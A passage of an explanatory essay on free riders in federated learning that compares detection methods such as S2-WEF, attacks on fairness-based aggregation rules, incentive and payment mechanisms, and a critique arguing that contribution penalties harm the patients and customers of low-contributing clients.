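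WEF-Defense adds these records up over the rounds, so a client that trains honestly at first and then stops can still pass as honest because of its earlier record. Motoki Nakamura of Fujitsu tested this by having 30% of clients start faking their training after two honest rounds. On handwritten digits, WEF-Defense's F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, was between 0.17 and 0.41. Nakamura's 2026 replacement, S2-WEF, evaluates each round separately.

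In each round, a client trains the model in many small steps. After each step, it calculates the average size of the change across the parameters in the model's second-to-last layer and gives one point to every parameter that changed by more than this average. At the end of the round, the client sends the table of points to the server along with its update, so a free rider has to invent both. The table reveals no training examples, but the server has to trust the client to compile it.

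**The similarity score.** The server keeps the shared models that it has sent out. From the last two, it computes the table that a free rider would produce by reusing the latest change. It then compares this simulated table, $F_g$, with the table $F_i$ from each client:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\cos(F_i, F_g)}{\lVert F_i - F_g \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

The numerator is large when the two tables have the same pattern, and the denominator is small when their numbers are close, so similar tables get a high score, which is suspicious. The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

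The server also compares the clients' tables with one another. It measures how far each client is from the average in its distance from the other tables, its similarity in pattern to them, and its number of points. A client that accounts for much of the total deviation gets a high deviation score.

The two scores detect different kinds of fake update. On the Adult dataset of census records, used to predict income, the deviation score alone detected every update that a free rider had made by adding noise to the shared model, while the similarity score detected none. When free riders used a disguise that Nakamura designed to imitate training steps, the similarity score detected 99.6% of the updates and the deviation score detected none.

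**Clustering and voting.** The server plots each client by its two scores, measured from the median client, and tries to divide the clients into two groups. If they don't separate clearly, it flags nobody. Otherwise, it treats the group farther from the median as suspicious and checks its members against a threshold for each score. If at least half of them exceed the same threshold, the server excludes the whole group's updates for that round, including any from clients whose own scores are below both thresholds.

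All of this assumes that most clients are honest. If the median client is dishonest, the server will judge suspicion against the wrong baseline. Nakamura tests with up to 40% free riders and defends the assumption with the earlier point that a majority of free riders would have nothing worth taking. But Fraboni and colleagues' free riders got a usable model even when they outnumbered honest clients nine to one. Self-interest alone may therefore not keep free riders below half, and an operator would need another reason to assume an honest majority, such as knowing its partners well.

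### What the F1 score hides

Nakamura tested S2-WEF in 40 settings, which combined four datasets, similar or heterogeneous data, and five kinds of fake. Each setting had ten clients, one of which began to free-ride in the third round. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.86 in the other.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged updates that really were fake, with recall, the share of fakes that the detector flagged:

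$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{fakes caught}}{2 \times \text{fakes caught} + \text{honest updates flagged} + \text{fakes missed}}$$

The F1 formula omits the honest updates that the detector correctly didn't flag, so the score doesn't measure how likely an honest client is to be flagged. It also gives equal weight to a missed fake and a wrongly excluded honest update.

F1 also doesn't depend on which honest clients are wrongly flagged. In a run of 50 rounds, the free rider would send 48 fake updates and the honest clients would send 452 real ones. A detector that caught every fake and wrongly flagged ten honest updates would have an F1 score of 0.91, whether the ten errors were spread among nine honest clients or all fell on the small clinic. Errors can cluster in this way. In the setting with the lowest score, four of the five runs went well, but in the fifth the detector wrongly flagged an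 honest client whose table happened to resemble the simulated one.

The false positive rates depend heavily on whether a free rider is present. In one set of tests with heterogeneous data and one free rider in ten clients, S2-WEF caught every fake update, with a precision of 91% on Adult and 96% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which means it wrongly flagged about 1% and 0.4% of honest updates. With no free riders, the rates were 8.8% and 9.7%. At those rates, a server with ten clients would exclude almost one honest update per round on average.

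This may be partly because the design sets the threshold for the deviation score just below the highest score in the round, so at least one client always exceeds it, even if all ten are honest. If the clustering step happens to separate that client from the rest, the vote will go against it.

F1 is not useful for evaluating a detector in a federation where every client is honest. With no free riders to catch, F1 is zero whether the detector raises one false alarm or 100. Many federations may have only honest clients, given how much they rely on existing relationships and contracts.

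These errors do little harm by the standard of the security view. Turning S2-WEF on when there were no free riders lowered the shared model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on Adult and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, both well within the variation between runs. But these figures are averages over all the data, and accuracy may have fallen further for the one client whose updates the server kept excluding.

S2-WEF also lets every client download the shared model, including those it has just flagged. Nakamura chose this because it supports accurate detection in later rounds, and acknowledges that it may raise fairness concerns. The policy limits the harm to an honest client flagged by mistake, but a free rider that S2-WEF catches in every round still receives the shared model. WEF-Defense was stricter and gave suspected free riders a separate model, built only from their own group's updates.

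### Looking for traces of training

Recasens and colleagues try to detect whether each client has trained. In one method, the server sends all clients the same 100 labelled images to train on alongside their own data, then checks whether each client's model has learned them. Another method infers from each update what mix of labels the client seems to hold, and looks for clients whose mix changes unusually between rounds. Both methods adapt techniques that attackers use to extract private information, so the server has to learn more about a client's data to confirm that the client used it.

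These methods worked well when clients had similar data. With eight clients, one of them a free rider, the test with the 100 images had an F1 score of 0.94 on CIFAR-10. With strongly heterogeneous data, its score fell to 0.30, and the score for the method based on changes in label mix fell from 0.90 to 0.20. A third method, which checks how closely a client's apparent label mix can be matched by blending the overall mix with a uniform one, held up better on CIFAR-10 and was nearly perfect on a dataset with 100 classes. Recasens and colleagues describe heterogeneous data as "natural camouflage" for free riders, because honest clients already differ so much from each other.

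S2-WEF's results come from a less demanding test. Both teams used the same kind of random process to give clients different mixes of labels, in which a smaller parameter makes the mixes more uneven. Nakamura set the parameter to 0.5, while the steep falls in Recasens and colleagues' results came at 0.1. S2-WEF may do better than its competitors at 0.1, but we can't tell from its 39 good results.

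### Attacks on fairness rules

If a rule rewards some clients or gives them extra influence, attackers can try to imitate those clients. This applies to fairness rules too, and it is one of the better arguments for treating free riders as a security threat.

Contribution scores are one target. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that clients with poor data could raise their scores under five scoring methods without lowering the shared model's accuracy. Many such methods reward a client for resembling the shared model, which it can do without good data. None of the six countermeasures tested was adequate. If a group of banks divided its profits by these scores, a cheating bank could take money from the others, and the model's accuracy would not reveal it. A federation that adopts collaborative fairness therefore needs security too.

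Performance fairness has a similar problem. One way to make a model work about equally well for everyone is *q-fair* federated learning, which gives more influence to clients for whom the model currently works badly. In the version that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, study, client $i$ multiplies its ordinary update $\Delta_i$ by a power of its loss $F_i$, the model's error on its data:

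$$u_i = F_i^{\,q}\,\Delta_i$$

With $q = 1$, a clinic with twice the loss sends an update twice as large. But the server receives only the product $u_i$, so it can't determine whether an update is large because the model performs badly for that client or because an attacker has scaled it up.

Sun and colleagues simulated rounds with ten honest clients and four attackers. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of unprotected q-fair learning fell from 77% to below 15% under three of the seven attacks. The obvious defence, rejecting unusually large updates, can also exclude honest clients, because the fairness rule leads clients that the model serves badly to send large updates. Across four datasets, one such defence rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the honest clients with the highest losses.

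Sun and colleagues' defence, FUSE, gives the server a small set of labelled examples. The server uses them to work out what an honest update should look like for each class, then checks whether some mixture of those patterns could have produced the update it received. On each of the four datasets, FUSE rejected no more than 10% of the high-loss honest updates and 86% to 99.8% of the malicious ones. It completely missed one subtle attack on news articles. The operator also has to set the expected number of attackers. When the operator expected four and there were none, the server rejected honest clients instead, much as S2-WEF does when nobody is free-riding.

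Other attacks target group fairness. A malicious client can train its model to treat men and women differently while keeping its overall accuracy normal, so that defences based on accuracy don't detect it. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a single client increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%. The paper also analyses FairFed, a rule that gives less weight to clients whose disparity is far from the federation's average, and proves that an attacker can keep its influence by matching that average while remaining biased.

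Their own rule, Fairis, uses the disparity itself. Each client reports $F_k$, which is 0 if its model is equally likely to give deserving members of both groups a favourable decision and 1 at the opposite extreme. Its weight among $K$ clients is then

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} (\eta - F_j)}$$

where the operator picks an $\eta$ slightly above 1. Suppose that $\eta = 1.01$ and three banks report disparities of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22. The biased bank gets a weight of about 0.09 instead of the third it would have under equal weighting. Its weight can never reach zero, so its customers always have some influence on the model.

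In tests on three financial datasets, Fairis cut the attacker's weight to between 0.005 and 0.18, compared with 0.21 to 0.40 under FedAvg. The benefit to honest clients was much less clear. On German credit records, their average disparity fell only from 0.39 to 0.36, and on Taiwanese records, the lower weight didn't make the models fairer.

Trivedi and colleagues state that Fairis works only if clients report their disparity honestly, which a client that is deliberately corrupting the model is unlikely to do. The rule also doesn't distinguish deliberate bias from bias that comes from a client's data. A bank with few female applicants may measure a large disparity partly by chance, and it would then lose influence just as a malicious client would.

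### Intent, and what attackers want

Threat models for free riding assume an intent that the server can't observe. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list free riding among attacks, but attribute it to lack of data, privacy concerns and insufficient computing power. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection* adds changes in budgets and priorities to these reasons. In simulations, researchers decide which clients have bad intentions. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* says one could model a free rider in several ways, up to a malicious client that tries to derail training.

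A defender of the security view can reply that motive doesn't matter. A clinic that has run out of computing power could say so and sit out the round. If it sends invented numbers instead, it has deceived the server, however sympathetic its reasons. This is a good reply when the numbers are known to be invented, but S2-WEF doesn't establish that. It finds that a client's table resembles a simulated fake or differs from the other clients' tables, and an honest client's table can do either. Calling the client an "attacker" makes deliberate deception seem better established than it is.

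Grouping free riders with poisoners also obscures how differently they behave. Chen and colleagues state in their threat model that a free rider's purpose is "not to harm the server". It wants the best model it can get, so it has an incentive to disturb the training as little as possible. A poisoner wants to change the model, so its updates have to push the model in some direction to succeed.

Robust aggregation often works by discounting updates that are far from the rest. Fraboni and colleagues observe that a free rider's update is, by design, about the same as the current shared model, so a search for outliers will tend to miss it. The clinic with unusual patients is likely to send an update that is farther from the rest. A filter against poisoners could therefore exclude the clinic and keep the free rider.

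Another difference is that a saboteur may do a lot of work to make the model fail, while a free rider is trying to save effort or protect its data and will stop if faking becomes more trouble than training. Nakamura suggests exploiting this by varying which layer of the model clients have to report on. Inventing convincing records for many layers of a large model could take so much computation that a client would do better to train honestly.

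## The view that free riding is a problem of incentives

Researchers who work on incentives propose changing what free riders gain and lose. If free riders would stop faking training once it left them worse off than real training would, an operator doesn't have to catch them.

With this approach, the operator doesn't have to work out which clients are dishonest, because the rules are set in advance and apply to everyone. It also doesn't need a theory of what each client deserves. If clients contribute nothing, the operator should look for the fault in its rules. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* contrasts obedient participants, who follow the protocol even when it is against their interests, with rational ones, who depart from it when they would benefit. It describes obedience as unrealistic in real distributed systems.

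### A shared model as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can stop others from using it. A model that the server sends to every client is a public good, at least until the server starts withholding it. Each client benefits from the others' data whether or not it contributes its own, so each has a reason to leave the contributing to others.

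Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, put this reasoning into mathematical form. All clients want an accurate model for the same task, and every unit of data is equally useful to all of them. If client $i$ gathers $m_i$ units at a cost of $c_i$ each, and receives a model trained on $M$ units in total, its utility is

$$u_i = a(M) - c_i m_i$$

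where $a(M)$ is the model's accuracy. The cost can include labelling, staff time and the risk to privacy. A free rider in this theory is a client that contributes no data. It doesn't have to fake anything.

Suppose $M$ units of data give an accuracy of $1 - 1/M$, so 10 units give 90% and 20 give 95%. The cost per unit is 0.01 for client 1 and 0.04 for client 2. A client working alone gathers data until another unit would add less accuracy than it costs. An extra unit adds about $1/M^2$, which falls to 0.01 at 10 units and to 0.04 at 5 units. Client 1 therefore gathers 10 units, and its utility, accuracy minus total cost, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Client 2 gathers 5 units and has a utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

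Now the server trains one model on everyone's data and gives it to both clients. Client 1 still gathers 10 units. Client 2 gets 90% accuracy without gathering any data, and a unit of its own would add only about 0.01 at a cost of 0.04, so it gathers none. Its utility rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Client 1 is no worse off, but together the two clients now gather 10 units instead of 15.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this for a Nash equilibrium, in which no client can gain by changing only its own contribution. If at least one client would find the task worth doing alone, only the client with the lowest cost gathers data, and it gathers no more than it would have alone. They call this "catastrophic free-riding".

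In this theory, the clients with higher costs free-ride. A clinic's costs may be high because its only radiologist has no time to label X-rays, while a bank may prefer to spend the money on something else. The theory treats the two alike. This makes it useful for predicting behaviour without judging anyone, but a rule that puts pressure on free riders will also affect clients like the clinic, which have little capacity to contribute.

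### Tying accuracy to contribution

Incentive schemes usually aim for individual rationality and incentive compatibility. In Karimireddy and colleagues' version, individual rationality means that the server must return a model at least as accurate as one the client could have trained on the data it contributed. Incentive compatibility means that each client does best by being honest, for example about its costs or its data.

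Karimireddy and colleagues propose a rule called accuracy shaping, which has three parts:

1. Until a client has contributed as much data as it would have gathered alone, it receives a model trained only on its own data.
2. After that, each extra unit earns it slightly more accuracy than the unit costs.
3. Once this brings the client up to the accuracy of the full model, it receives the full model, and the server has nothing more to offer.

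Under this rule, client 2 gets an accuracy of 0.8 for its first 5 units and just over 0.04 for each unit after that. If client 1 stays at 10 units and client 2 contributes $m$, the server's best model has an accuracy of $1 - 1/(10+m)$. Client 2 will keep contributing until this model would leave it with the same utility as working alone:

$$1 - \frac{1}{10+m} - 0.04m = 0.6$$

This simplifies to $m^2 = 75$, so the rule can draw up to 8.66 units from a client that would otherwise contribute none. Client 2 reaches an accuracy of 0.946 but spends 0.346, which leaves it no better off than if it had never joined.

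Client 1 would not keep gathering 10 units, though, if it could have the full model however little it contributed. It would rely on client 2's data in place of most of its own and gather only 1.34 units. The server therefore has to apply the rule to both clients, and they then contribute 16 and 9 units.

| Arrangement | Data from client 1 | Data from client 2 | Accuracy | Utility of client 1 | Utility of client 2 |
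|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 10 | 5 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Everyone gets the shared model | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rule for client 2, with client 1 held at 10 | 10 | 8.66 | 0.946 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Rule for both clients | 16 | 9 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The rule raises the total from 10 units to 25, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other rule can collect more data while satisfying individual rationality. But the clients' utilities add up to 1.4, the same as if they had worked alone and less than the 1.7 they totaled when client 2 was free-riding.

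Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the whole benefit goes to the people who use the model. In their main example, a government agency makes self-driving car companies share data, and more accurate models could save lives. Hospitals might accept such a rule for their patients' sake. But a company that wants to help itself would have little reason to prefer a federation with this rule to working alone.

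The server also has to know each client's costs, and clients have a reason to exaggerate them. If client 2 convinced the server that its cost was 0.05 per unit, the server would offer it more accuracy per unit. With client 1 held at 10, client 2 would then contribute only 7.8 units and raise its utility from 0.60 to 0.63. The basic rule is therefore incentive compatible only if the server can check costs. Karimireddy and colleagues describe another version for when it can't, which gets clients to report truthfully but collects less from them.

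If the server instead underestimates client 2's cost as 0.03, it will offer too little accuracy for each extra unit. Client 2 will stop at 5 units and, despite being honest, receive a model with an accuracy of 0.8 instead of the 0.93 the server could provide.

### Whether the rule is fair

When the rule applies to both clients, client 1 supplies 16 of the 25 units of data, but client 2 spends more, 0.36 compared with 0.16. Both receive the same model. The theory predicts what each client will do, but it doesn't settle whether a fair rule should reward the amount of data supplied or the amount spent.

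Karimireddy and colleagues describe the withheld model as a threat that the server never has to carry out, since every client ends up contributing enough to earn the full model. This assumes that every client can contribute more. Suppose client 2 is a clinic with only 3 units of data. It will get a model with an accuracy of 0.67 even though the server could give it one with 0.92, and withholding the better model will not bring in any extra data.

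If an operator makes an exception for small clinics, large hospitals might hide data and pretend to be small. This is a reason to check how much data a clinic has rather than to refuse the exception. If the operator can check, giving a small clinic the full model doesn't harm the federation or weaken anyone else's incentive to contribute.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, make a similar distinction with two hospitals, one of which has less data. They consider it reasonable to aim for equal error rates if that hospital is smaller and has fewer resources, but to reward the other if the two have similar resources and one has made less effort to collect data. A federation can't fully achieve both aims at once, so to choose between them it has to know why a client contributes little, which the incentive view was supposed to make unnecessary.

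### When clients' data differ

Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge a significant limitation of their theory, which treats all data as equally useful to everyone. If clients' data differ, a client that withholds its data gets a model that suits it less well, so it has a reason to contribute even without a special rule.

Donahue and Kleinberg have a formula for this in a simple case, where each client wants to estimate an average. When two clients share one model, client $j$'s expected error is

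$$\text{err}_j = \frac{\mu}{N} + 2\sigma^2 \left(\frac{n_k}{N}\right)^2$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples from the other client, $N$ is the total number of examples, $\mu$ measures how noisy the examples are, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the clients' true averages differ. The first term falls as the federation gathers more data. The second term grows with the other client's share of the data, because the model then fits that client better.

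Suppose a clinic has 10 examples and a hospital has 40, with $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. Working alone, the clinic has an error of 1.0 and the hospital 0.25. Sharing a model reduces these errors to 0.33 and 0.21. Both clients gain, and the hospital still has the lower error even though the server hasn't penalised anyone. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that this gap has a limit, because if a small client's error is out of proportion to its share of the data, at least one client would do better by leaving.

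Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, confirmed on handwriting data that it matters which client the data comes from. They trained models on a fixed number of examples from two clients and varied each client's share. The model's error on the first client's data fell as that client's share grew. In a federation like this, one client is unlikely to contribute all the data.

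Differences between clients can also make cooperation harder. Suppose two clinics both need a model that recognises diseases A and B. Disease A makes up 98% of cases at the first clinic and 2% at the second, and disease B makes up the rest. If each clinic labels one case, they will probably cover both diseases. If one clinic does nothing, the other must label cases until its rare disease appears, which takes 50 cases on average. Neither clinic can then do less without losing the model it needs, so this arrangement may persist. Procaccia and colleagues prove that in some federations even the best equilibrium requires arbitrarily many times more work than full cooperation.

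Sometimes no stable arrangement exists. In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) study clients that want to reach a target accuracy while contributing as little data as possible. They call an arrangement stable if no client could contribute less and still reach its target. Their counterexample works like three clients in a circle, where A's data serve A and B, B's data serve B and C, and C's data serve C and A. If A and B contribute, B can stop, because A's data are enough for it. C then has no useful data and has to start contributing, which lets A stop, and the cycle continues forever.

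Blum and colleagues also show that the client with the most useful data may be the free rider. If one client's data are useful to everybody, the plan that needs the least data overall has that client contribute much of it. But the client reaches its own target as soon as anyone else contributes, so it has no reason to follow the plan.

They then tested how much a client could hold back under ordinary FedAvg. Four simulated clients trained a model to recognise handwritten letters, each aiming for 70% accuracy on its own data. When one client used only a quarter of its data, it still had a 94% chance of reaching the target in time. No client could have reached the target alone with half its data or less. With an algorithm that requires less work from clients once they have reached their targets, the chance fell to 45%. However, this algorithm shifts the work to clients that have not yet reached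 their targets, which in this test would tend to be those with harder data.

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) presents a newer algorithm that lets clients adjust how much data they use in every round, in steps that lead towards an equilibrium.

### Paying clients

Money can create an incentive without making anyone's model worse. In the example with two clients, client 1 can gather more data most cheaply, and their combined utility is highest when client 1 gathers about 14 units and client 2 none. If client 2 pays 0.02 to client 1 to gather the extra 4 units, accuracy rises to 0.93 and their utilities to about 0.81 and 0.91. Both are better off than when client 2 was free riding, though client 2 still contributes no data. In *Incentives in Federated Learning*, Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues design payments between clients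 that maximize total welfare in this way. According to Procaccia and colleagues, these payments need no outside money, but the design assumes that everyone's data are interchangeable.

The server can also buy updates from clients by auction. According to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, the most common type in federated learning is the reverse auction, in which the server announces what it needs, clients bid a price for their updates, and the lowest bids win. A clinic with high costs would tend to lose such an auction, and the model would then not learn from its patients, even though nobody had accused the clinic of anything.

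Procaccia and colleagues propose reimbursing clients instead. Each client tells a planner what its data are like, and the planner works out how many examples each should contribute. The payment to client $i$ is

$$p_i = c_i m_i + C_i$$

which covers the client's costs plus a constant that doesn't depend on its report. Since contributing costs the client nothing overall, it only has to care about getting a good enough model. Lying about its data could make the planner gather the wrong examples, so honesty is the best policy. Under certain conditions, Procaccia and colleagues prove for two clients that this is the only payment rule of its kind that rewards honesty.

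The disadvantage is that someone has to provide the money. The planner can charge a fixed fee for joining by making $C_i$ negative, but a fee large enough to cover the full cost could drive clients away. The scheme also assumes that clients supply the data they promised, but the planner can't see that data. A detector such as S2-WEF might help check whether clients keep their promises, but *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* leaves the design of matching incentives to future work.

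Peer prediction is a way to pay for honest work without checking it directly. The server compares clients' reports with each other and pays them for agreeing more often than chance would explain. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, adapt this to model updates. In one version, each client reports whether its training moved each of the model's parameters up or down. The server pairs it with another client and pays

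$$\mathbb{1}[r_1^k = r_2^k] - \mathbb{1}[r_1^p = r_2^q]$$

The first term is 1 if the two clients' reports match on parameter $k$, and 0 otherwise. The second term makes the same comparison for reports on two different parameters, $p$ and $q$, which should match only by chance.

Suppose that up and down are equally common and two honest clients agree on 70% of the parameters. Each then earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per parameter on average. A client that guesses at random, or always reports "up", earns nothing. One that reverses all its reports earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

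Witt and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated clients adapting language models for general use, finance, medicine and coding. Free riders received rewards of about zero, and saboteurs that reversed their updates received strongly negative rewards. The method requires more than half of the clients to be honest. It also assumes that reports from a client that makes no effort are unrelated to the right answer. A free rider that reused the last change in the shared model might break this assumption, because its reports would probably agree with the honest clients' reports more often than they would by chance.

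The scheme rewards honesty, but it pays some honest clients less than others. If a clinic had unusual patients and so agreed with the others on only 55% of the parameters, it would earn 0.05, a quarter of what they earn, though it would still have no reason to cheat. In a five-client trial on circuit board inspection, Witt and colleagues' method paid a client with low-quality data less than the rest, as intended. But a client whose data are merely different could also earn less, even if no other client can supply similar data.

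Other schemes combine several scores. In *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025), a client's reward depends on its contribution, its speed and a reliability score, so a clinic with slow computers earns less for the same data. The server removes clients whose reliability score is too low. Madabushi and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, ten of which lied about things like their computing resources. When clients had similar data, the server removed all ten liars and no honest clients. On census data that differed between clients, the server removed no honest clients with a lenient threshold but missed 1.4 liars on average. With the strictest threshold, it removed every liar but also ten of the 90 honest clients.

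### How real clients behave

The experiments so far used simulated clients, and there is little evidence about real ones. Kuo and colleagues interviewed people about cross-silo projects and report no case of a client faking its updates. This could mean that clients are honest or that nobody checks.

The interviews also suggest that faking updates would often save little. One researcher described institutions with only dozens or perhaps the low hundreds of examples each, so the cost of computing was not a concern. Much of the expense comes before training starts, when organisations negotiate contracts, get legal approval and put their data into a common format. A client has to do most of this to join. Such a client is more likely to be tempted to join with little data, or to let others go first, than to pretend to train.

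Some federations seem to tolerate unequal contributions. One interviewee described a large network with an "inner circle" of experienced organisations that lead and an "outer circle" of others that are happy to take part because they see the benefits. Kuo and colleagues say that inner circles are typically the organisations with the most technical skill or the largest investments. These federations reward large contributors with influence, which doesn't require giving anyone else a worse model.

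Open networks that pay people to train language models are closer to what the theory describes, because anyone can join and earn real money. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, a scoring system that runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in tokens. They used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters without controlling who took part. Gauntlet first filters out contributors that are offline or out of sync with the others. It then measures how much each update reduces the model's error and keeps a running rating for each contributor, similar to a chess rating.

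The designers clearly expected cheating, since Gauntlet also checks that contributors do not just repeat each other's work. *Covenant-72B* (2026), which reports on a much larger model trained with Gauntlet, explains one such check. The network assigns each contributor some data and tests the contributor's update on that data and on other data. The update should help most on the assigned data. If it helps more on the other data, the contributor gets a negative score. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, describe a related system that pays contributors in proportion to how much they add and includes ways to detect collusion.

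These projects show that a network can train a language model with strangers if it scores and pays them. They don't show how many would have cheated otherwise, and payment doesn't always follow performance closely. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of nearly two years of rewards across the Bittensor network, recommends several changes to tie rewards more closely to performance.

Gauntlet's check on assigned data would also be hard to copy in a federation of hospitals. The network knows which data each contributor should have used, but the federation's server doesn't have the hospitals' data, so it can't run the same test. A hospital's low score could therefore be the result of unusual patients, an explanation that isn't available to a contributor whose data was assigned by an open network.

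### Mistaken penalties

If a detector catches a cheat with probability $q$ and wrongly flags an honest client with probability $p$, then with a penalty of size $L$ the cheat loses $qL$ on average and the honest client loses $pL$. The incentive to be honest is the difference, $(q-p)L$. A larger penalty strengthens this incentive but also makes joining less attractive to honest clients.

Accuracy shaping already requires so much data that clients gain nothing by joining, so any risk of such mistakes would leave them worse off than if they stayed out. In the earlier case, client 1 stays at 10 units and client 2 contributes 8.66. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the server will wrongly refuse client 2 the model, which is close to the rate at which MURIM's strictest setting removed honest clients. If client 2 can still train a model on its own data when this happens, the most the server can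 require falls only slightly, to about 8.5 units. If client 2 would be left with no model at all, the limit falls to 6.1 units, and client 2 would not join if the server still required 8.66.

In theory, then, mistaken penalties reduce cooperation, and by more when the client has nothing to fall back on. Real organisations may also react to the accusation itself. Karimireddy and colleagues cite a 2019 computational study by Choi and Robertson to claim that people become less willing to contribute if they merely believe that others are free-riding. A detector that wrongly flags honest hospitals could spread that belief in a federation where everyone is contributing. But Choi and Robertson's participants were simulated too, so it is unclear how strongly a real hospital or bank would react.

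## The view that penalties protect the system and not the people it serves

Mistaken penalties can harm the people clients serve as well as the clients themselves. When a hospital receives a worse model, its patients get worse diagnoses. Taik and colleagues base their criticism on this harm in a paper published at an AI and ethics conference in October 2025. They argue that much of the research on fairness in federated learning protects the system from misuse when it should protect the people the system serves.

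Their argument about free riders has four steps:

1. Free riders may be a real risk, but stopping them has more to do with robustness against attack than with algorithmic fairness.
2. Researchers who call it fairness obscure the fact that the penalties mainly protect the system.
3. The name also makes the penalties hard to question. Robustness researchers often admit that they can misjudge honest clients, and they provide ways to correct the mistake. Collaborative fairness schemes frequently present penalties for low contributors as just in themselves.
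4. This leaves little room to ask whether a low contributor lacked resources or acted in bad faith.

They also object to contribution-based rewards more generally. Clients start with unequal resources and different data, so a client may lose out merely because its data are unlike the majority's. They grant that such rewards may seem reasonable between parties of equal power, such as companies working together.

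### What the literature review counted

Taik and colleagues searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, for papers on fairness or bias in federated learning up to December 2024. They kept 121 and recorded which kind of fairness each paper addressed, whose interests it considered, which stage of training it tried to change, and what data it used for testing.

Of these papers, 26 were about collaborative fairness. Five were grounded in real uses, and three more offered motivating examples. Only one, on detecting attacks on electricity grids, ran experiments on data relevant to its stated use. A good example of the gap is the scheme CFFL, which Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, motivate with banks that want to predict the creditworthiness of small businesses, but test on handwritten digits and census records.

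Both the preprint and the published version of the review also mistakenly say that collaborative fairness makes up "almost a third" of the papers. The correct share is 21% (26 of 121), and a chart in the review gives nearly the same figure, with larger shares for performance fairness and group fairness each. The critics therefore overstate how much of the field their objection applies to, though this doesn't affect the objection itself.

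The counts show that researchers have rarely tested these penalties in the places where they propose to use them, but they aren't evidence that anyone has been harmed. Interviews by Kuo and colleagues suggest that real federations hardly use contribution scoring, so the harms that Taik and colleagues describe are mostly predictions.

### Who bears the harm

In the RFFL test, the accuracy of the smallest honest client's model fell from 97% to 86%. A clinic's X-ray model with the same drop would misread 14 images in every 100 instead of 3. A bank with a degraded model might block more legitimate payments or turn down more customers who would have repaid their loans. Taik and colleagues conclude that the harm falls on the patient or customer, not the institution.

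This is a problem even when the client really is a free rider. The fair play argument applies to a hospital that chose to join the federation, but its patients didn't choose to join, and most of them won't know that the federation exists. If the hospital fakes its updates and loses access to the model, the penalty falls partly on people who did nothing wrong. The federation could instead charge the hospital a fee or take away its vote, although a large fee could also affect patients.

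CFFL shows that a scheme can penalise a client without any sign of bad faith. The server turns each client's validation accuracy into a reputation $c_j$. When clients have different amounts of data, client $j$ may then download

$$\frac{c_j}{\max_k c_k} \times \frac{n_j}{\max_k n_k} \times D$$

of the $D$ parameter changes in the aggregate, where $n_j$ is the size of its dataset. Suppose the largest hospital has 5,000 X-rays and the clinic has 500. Even if their reputations are equal, the clinic gets only a tenth of the changes. The formula penalises it directly for being small.

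Lyu and colleagues' wording also reflects this view. They call the formula that converts accuracy into reputation a "punishment function" and warn that if the threshold for removal is too low, low contributors might "sneak into" the system undetected. Elsewhere they explain that contributions differ because clients have data of different quality and quantity, but they still treat honest low contributors the same way as free riders.

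They could reply that joining left nobody worse off, since every client in their tests ended up with a more accurate model than it could have trained alone. This is an important defence, but it may not hold generally. In Xu and Lyu's later comparison, the average client did worse under CFFL than alone.

*FedCMC* (2025) applies the same principle to medicine. It trains a model across several medical centres to predict, before surgery, whether endometrial cancer has grown into the muscle of the womb. It gives more influence to centres that contribute more, and those centres see larger improvements in performance. The paper's conclusion presents this as a gain in fairness that will encourage participation. A patient at a centre that contributes little might not consider it fair, although she may still be better off than without the federation.

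The critique depends on whether large hospitals would leave if the clinic got a model as good as theirs. If they would, the penalty helps the clinic's patients, because without it the clinic would have only its own model. If the large hospitals would stay anyway, the penalty makes the model less accurate for the clinic's patients without benefiting anyone else's. Taik and colleagues don't estimate how often clients would leave, and neither do most of the researchers they criticise.

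Their framework covers several other kinds of harm. Two of them bear most directly on penalties:

- *Allocative harm* is an unfair distribution of benefits or resources. A client might lose rewards because the server underrates its contribution, or people in a poorly represented region might be refused credit.
- *Reputational harm* occurs when a defence mistakes an honest client for an attacker. The client may lose payments, future projects and potential partners, and other clients may become less willing to take part.

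Taik and colleagues also describe a feedback loop they call collaboration bias. A clinic with rare cases gets a low score and a poor reward, so it has less reason to stay. If it leaves, the model learns less about those cases, and similar clinics have less to gain from joining. The loop depends on how the server measures contribution, because the clinic could score high if the test data include enough of the rare cases.

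### Whether free riding is a question of fairness

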